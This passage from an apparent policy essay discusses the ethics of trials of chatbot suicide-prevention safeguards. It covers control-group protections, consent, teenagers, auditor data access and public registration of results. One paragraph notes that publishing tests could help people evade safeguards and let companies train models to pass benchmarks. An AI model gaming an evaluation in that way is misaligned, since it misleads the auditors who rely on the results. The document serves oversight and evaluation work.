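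The comparison group must still have every safeguard that users should get outside a trial. The chatbot should ask about suicide, refuse to describe methods, show a working crisis number and bring in a person during an emergency. Researchers should not randomise suicidal users to receive messages that make them feel guilty for saying goodbye in order to measure the harm. Those messages have no plausible benefit for the user, so a company can remove them without a trial.

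Valid consent is hard to obtain because accepting an app's terms of service doesn't amount to agreeing to a suicide prevention trial, and someone in crisis is poorly placed to decide whether to join one. A company could invite all adult users when they open an account or during an ordinary conversation, explain that some features vary at random, and ask again before any trial that involves surveys or medical records. People who agree will differ from those who don't, so the results may not apply to the most private users.

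The Newcastle team avoided part of this problem by randomising patients first and asking them about the postcards afterwards. An ethics committee might allow the same for a small change, such as the wording of a referral. A company that profits from its users' attention has a weaker case than a public hospital for doing this with anything more intrusive. Teenagers need particular care because asking a parent for permission could reveal suicidal thoughts that the teenager has told nobody else about.

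### Access to data and publication

Outside researchers currently depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave Transluce special access, and Transluce published its transcripts and a template of its legal agreements, which lets others judge how independent the work was. But a company that expects bad results can refuse. Stanford University's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* recommends that lawmakers designate independent evaluators, make developers give external auditors access to their models, and require reports on performance and safety.

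Auditors also need records of what happened after a conversation, held somewhere secure where approved researchers can analyse them without taking copies. Companies will object that publishing every test helps people get round the safeguards and lets rivals train their models to pass. Rein and colleagues kept half of their conversations private to prevent such training. Evaluators can likewise withhold the most dangerous test messages and still publish the failure rates.

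Companies should register each trial publicly before it starts and publish the result, whatever it is, within a fixed time. Each report should state how many people enrolled, were lost to follow-up and were harmed, and which model version they used, because the company may have replaced that version before anyone reads the report. Three of the 25 models in *DistressBench* had gone offline before Rein and colleagues could run their last experiment on them.

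Companies should report null results with confidence intervals. Otherwise, a company could run a trial of 200 people, find no significant difference and drop a safeguard that works. Evidence that a feature causes harm matters just as much to competitors, who may be about to introduce the same feature.
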